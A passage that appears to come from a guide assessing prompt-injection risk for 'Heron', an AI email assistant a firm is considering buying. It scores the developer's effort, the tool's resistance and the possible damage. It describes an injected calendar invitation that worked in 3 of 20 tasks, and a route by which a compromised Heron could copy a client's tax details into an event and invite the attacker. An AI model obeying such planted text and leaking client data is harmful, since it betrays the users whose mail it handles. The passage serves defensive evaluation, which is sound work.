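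The possible damage from an injection depends on the version. In the trial version, Heron asks for approval before sending any email and shows the recipient and the full text. Its code blocks outside images and turns links into plain text. An injection can still distort a summary, but the firm finds no way for it to send data out. The paid version can also create calendar events and invite guests, who receive the event's description. The developer's documentation doesn't say whether Heron asks for approval before it sends an invitation.

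| Question | Score | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Medium | 58% chance of adaptive testing | Low, because the likelihoods are guesses |
| Resistance | Low | An adapted invitation worked in 3 of 20 new tasks | Fairly high for invitations, low for other channels |
| Possible damage | Low in the trial version, possibly high in the paid one | Approval covers email but perhaps not invitations | High for the trial version, low for the paid one |

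The firm shouldn't average these scores, because a developer's effort doesn't make up for an open route for data to leave the mailbox. It should look for the fact most likely to change its decision. Proof that the developer had tested Heron would raise the score for effort, but the invitation attack would still work. More test attempts would narrow the range for resistance, but even if the attack succeeded only 5 percent of the time, an attacker who sent 20 invitations would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent.

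The firm most needs to find out whether the paid version asks for approval before it invites an outside guest. If it doesn't, a successful injection could make Heron copy a client's tax details into an event and invite the attacker. The firm can check in a few minutes by getting a trial of the paid version and asking Heron to invite an outside address that the firm controls to a meeting. If an approval box appears with the guest's address and the event's full description, the firm could reasonably use Heron for routine mail, as long as employees open important messages themselves. If the invitation goes out without that box, the firm should buy Heron only if event creation can be switched off.
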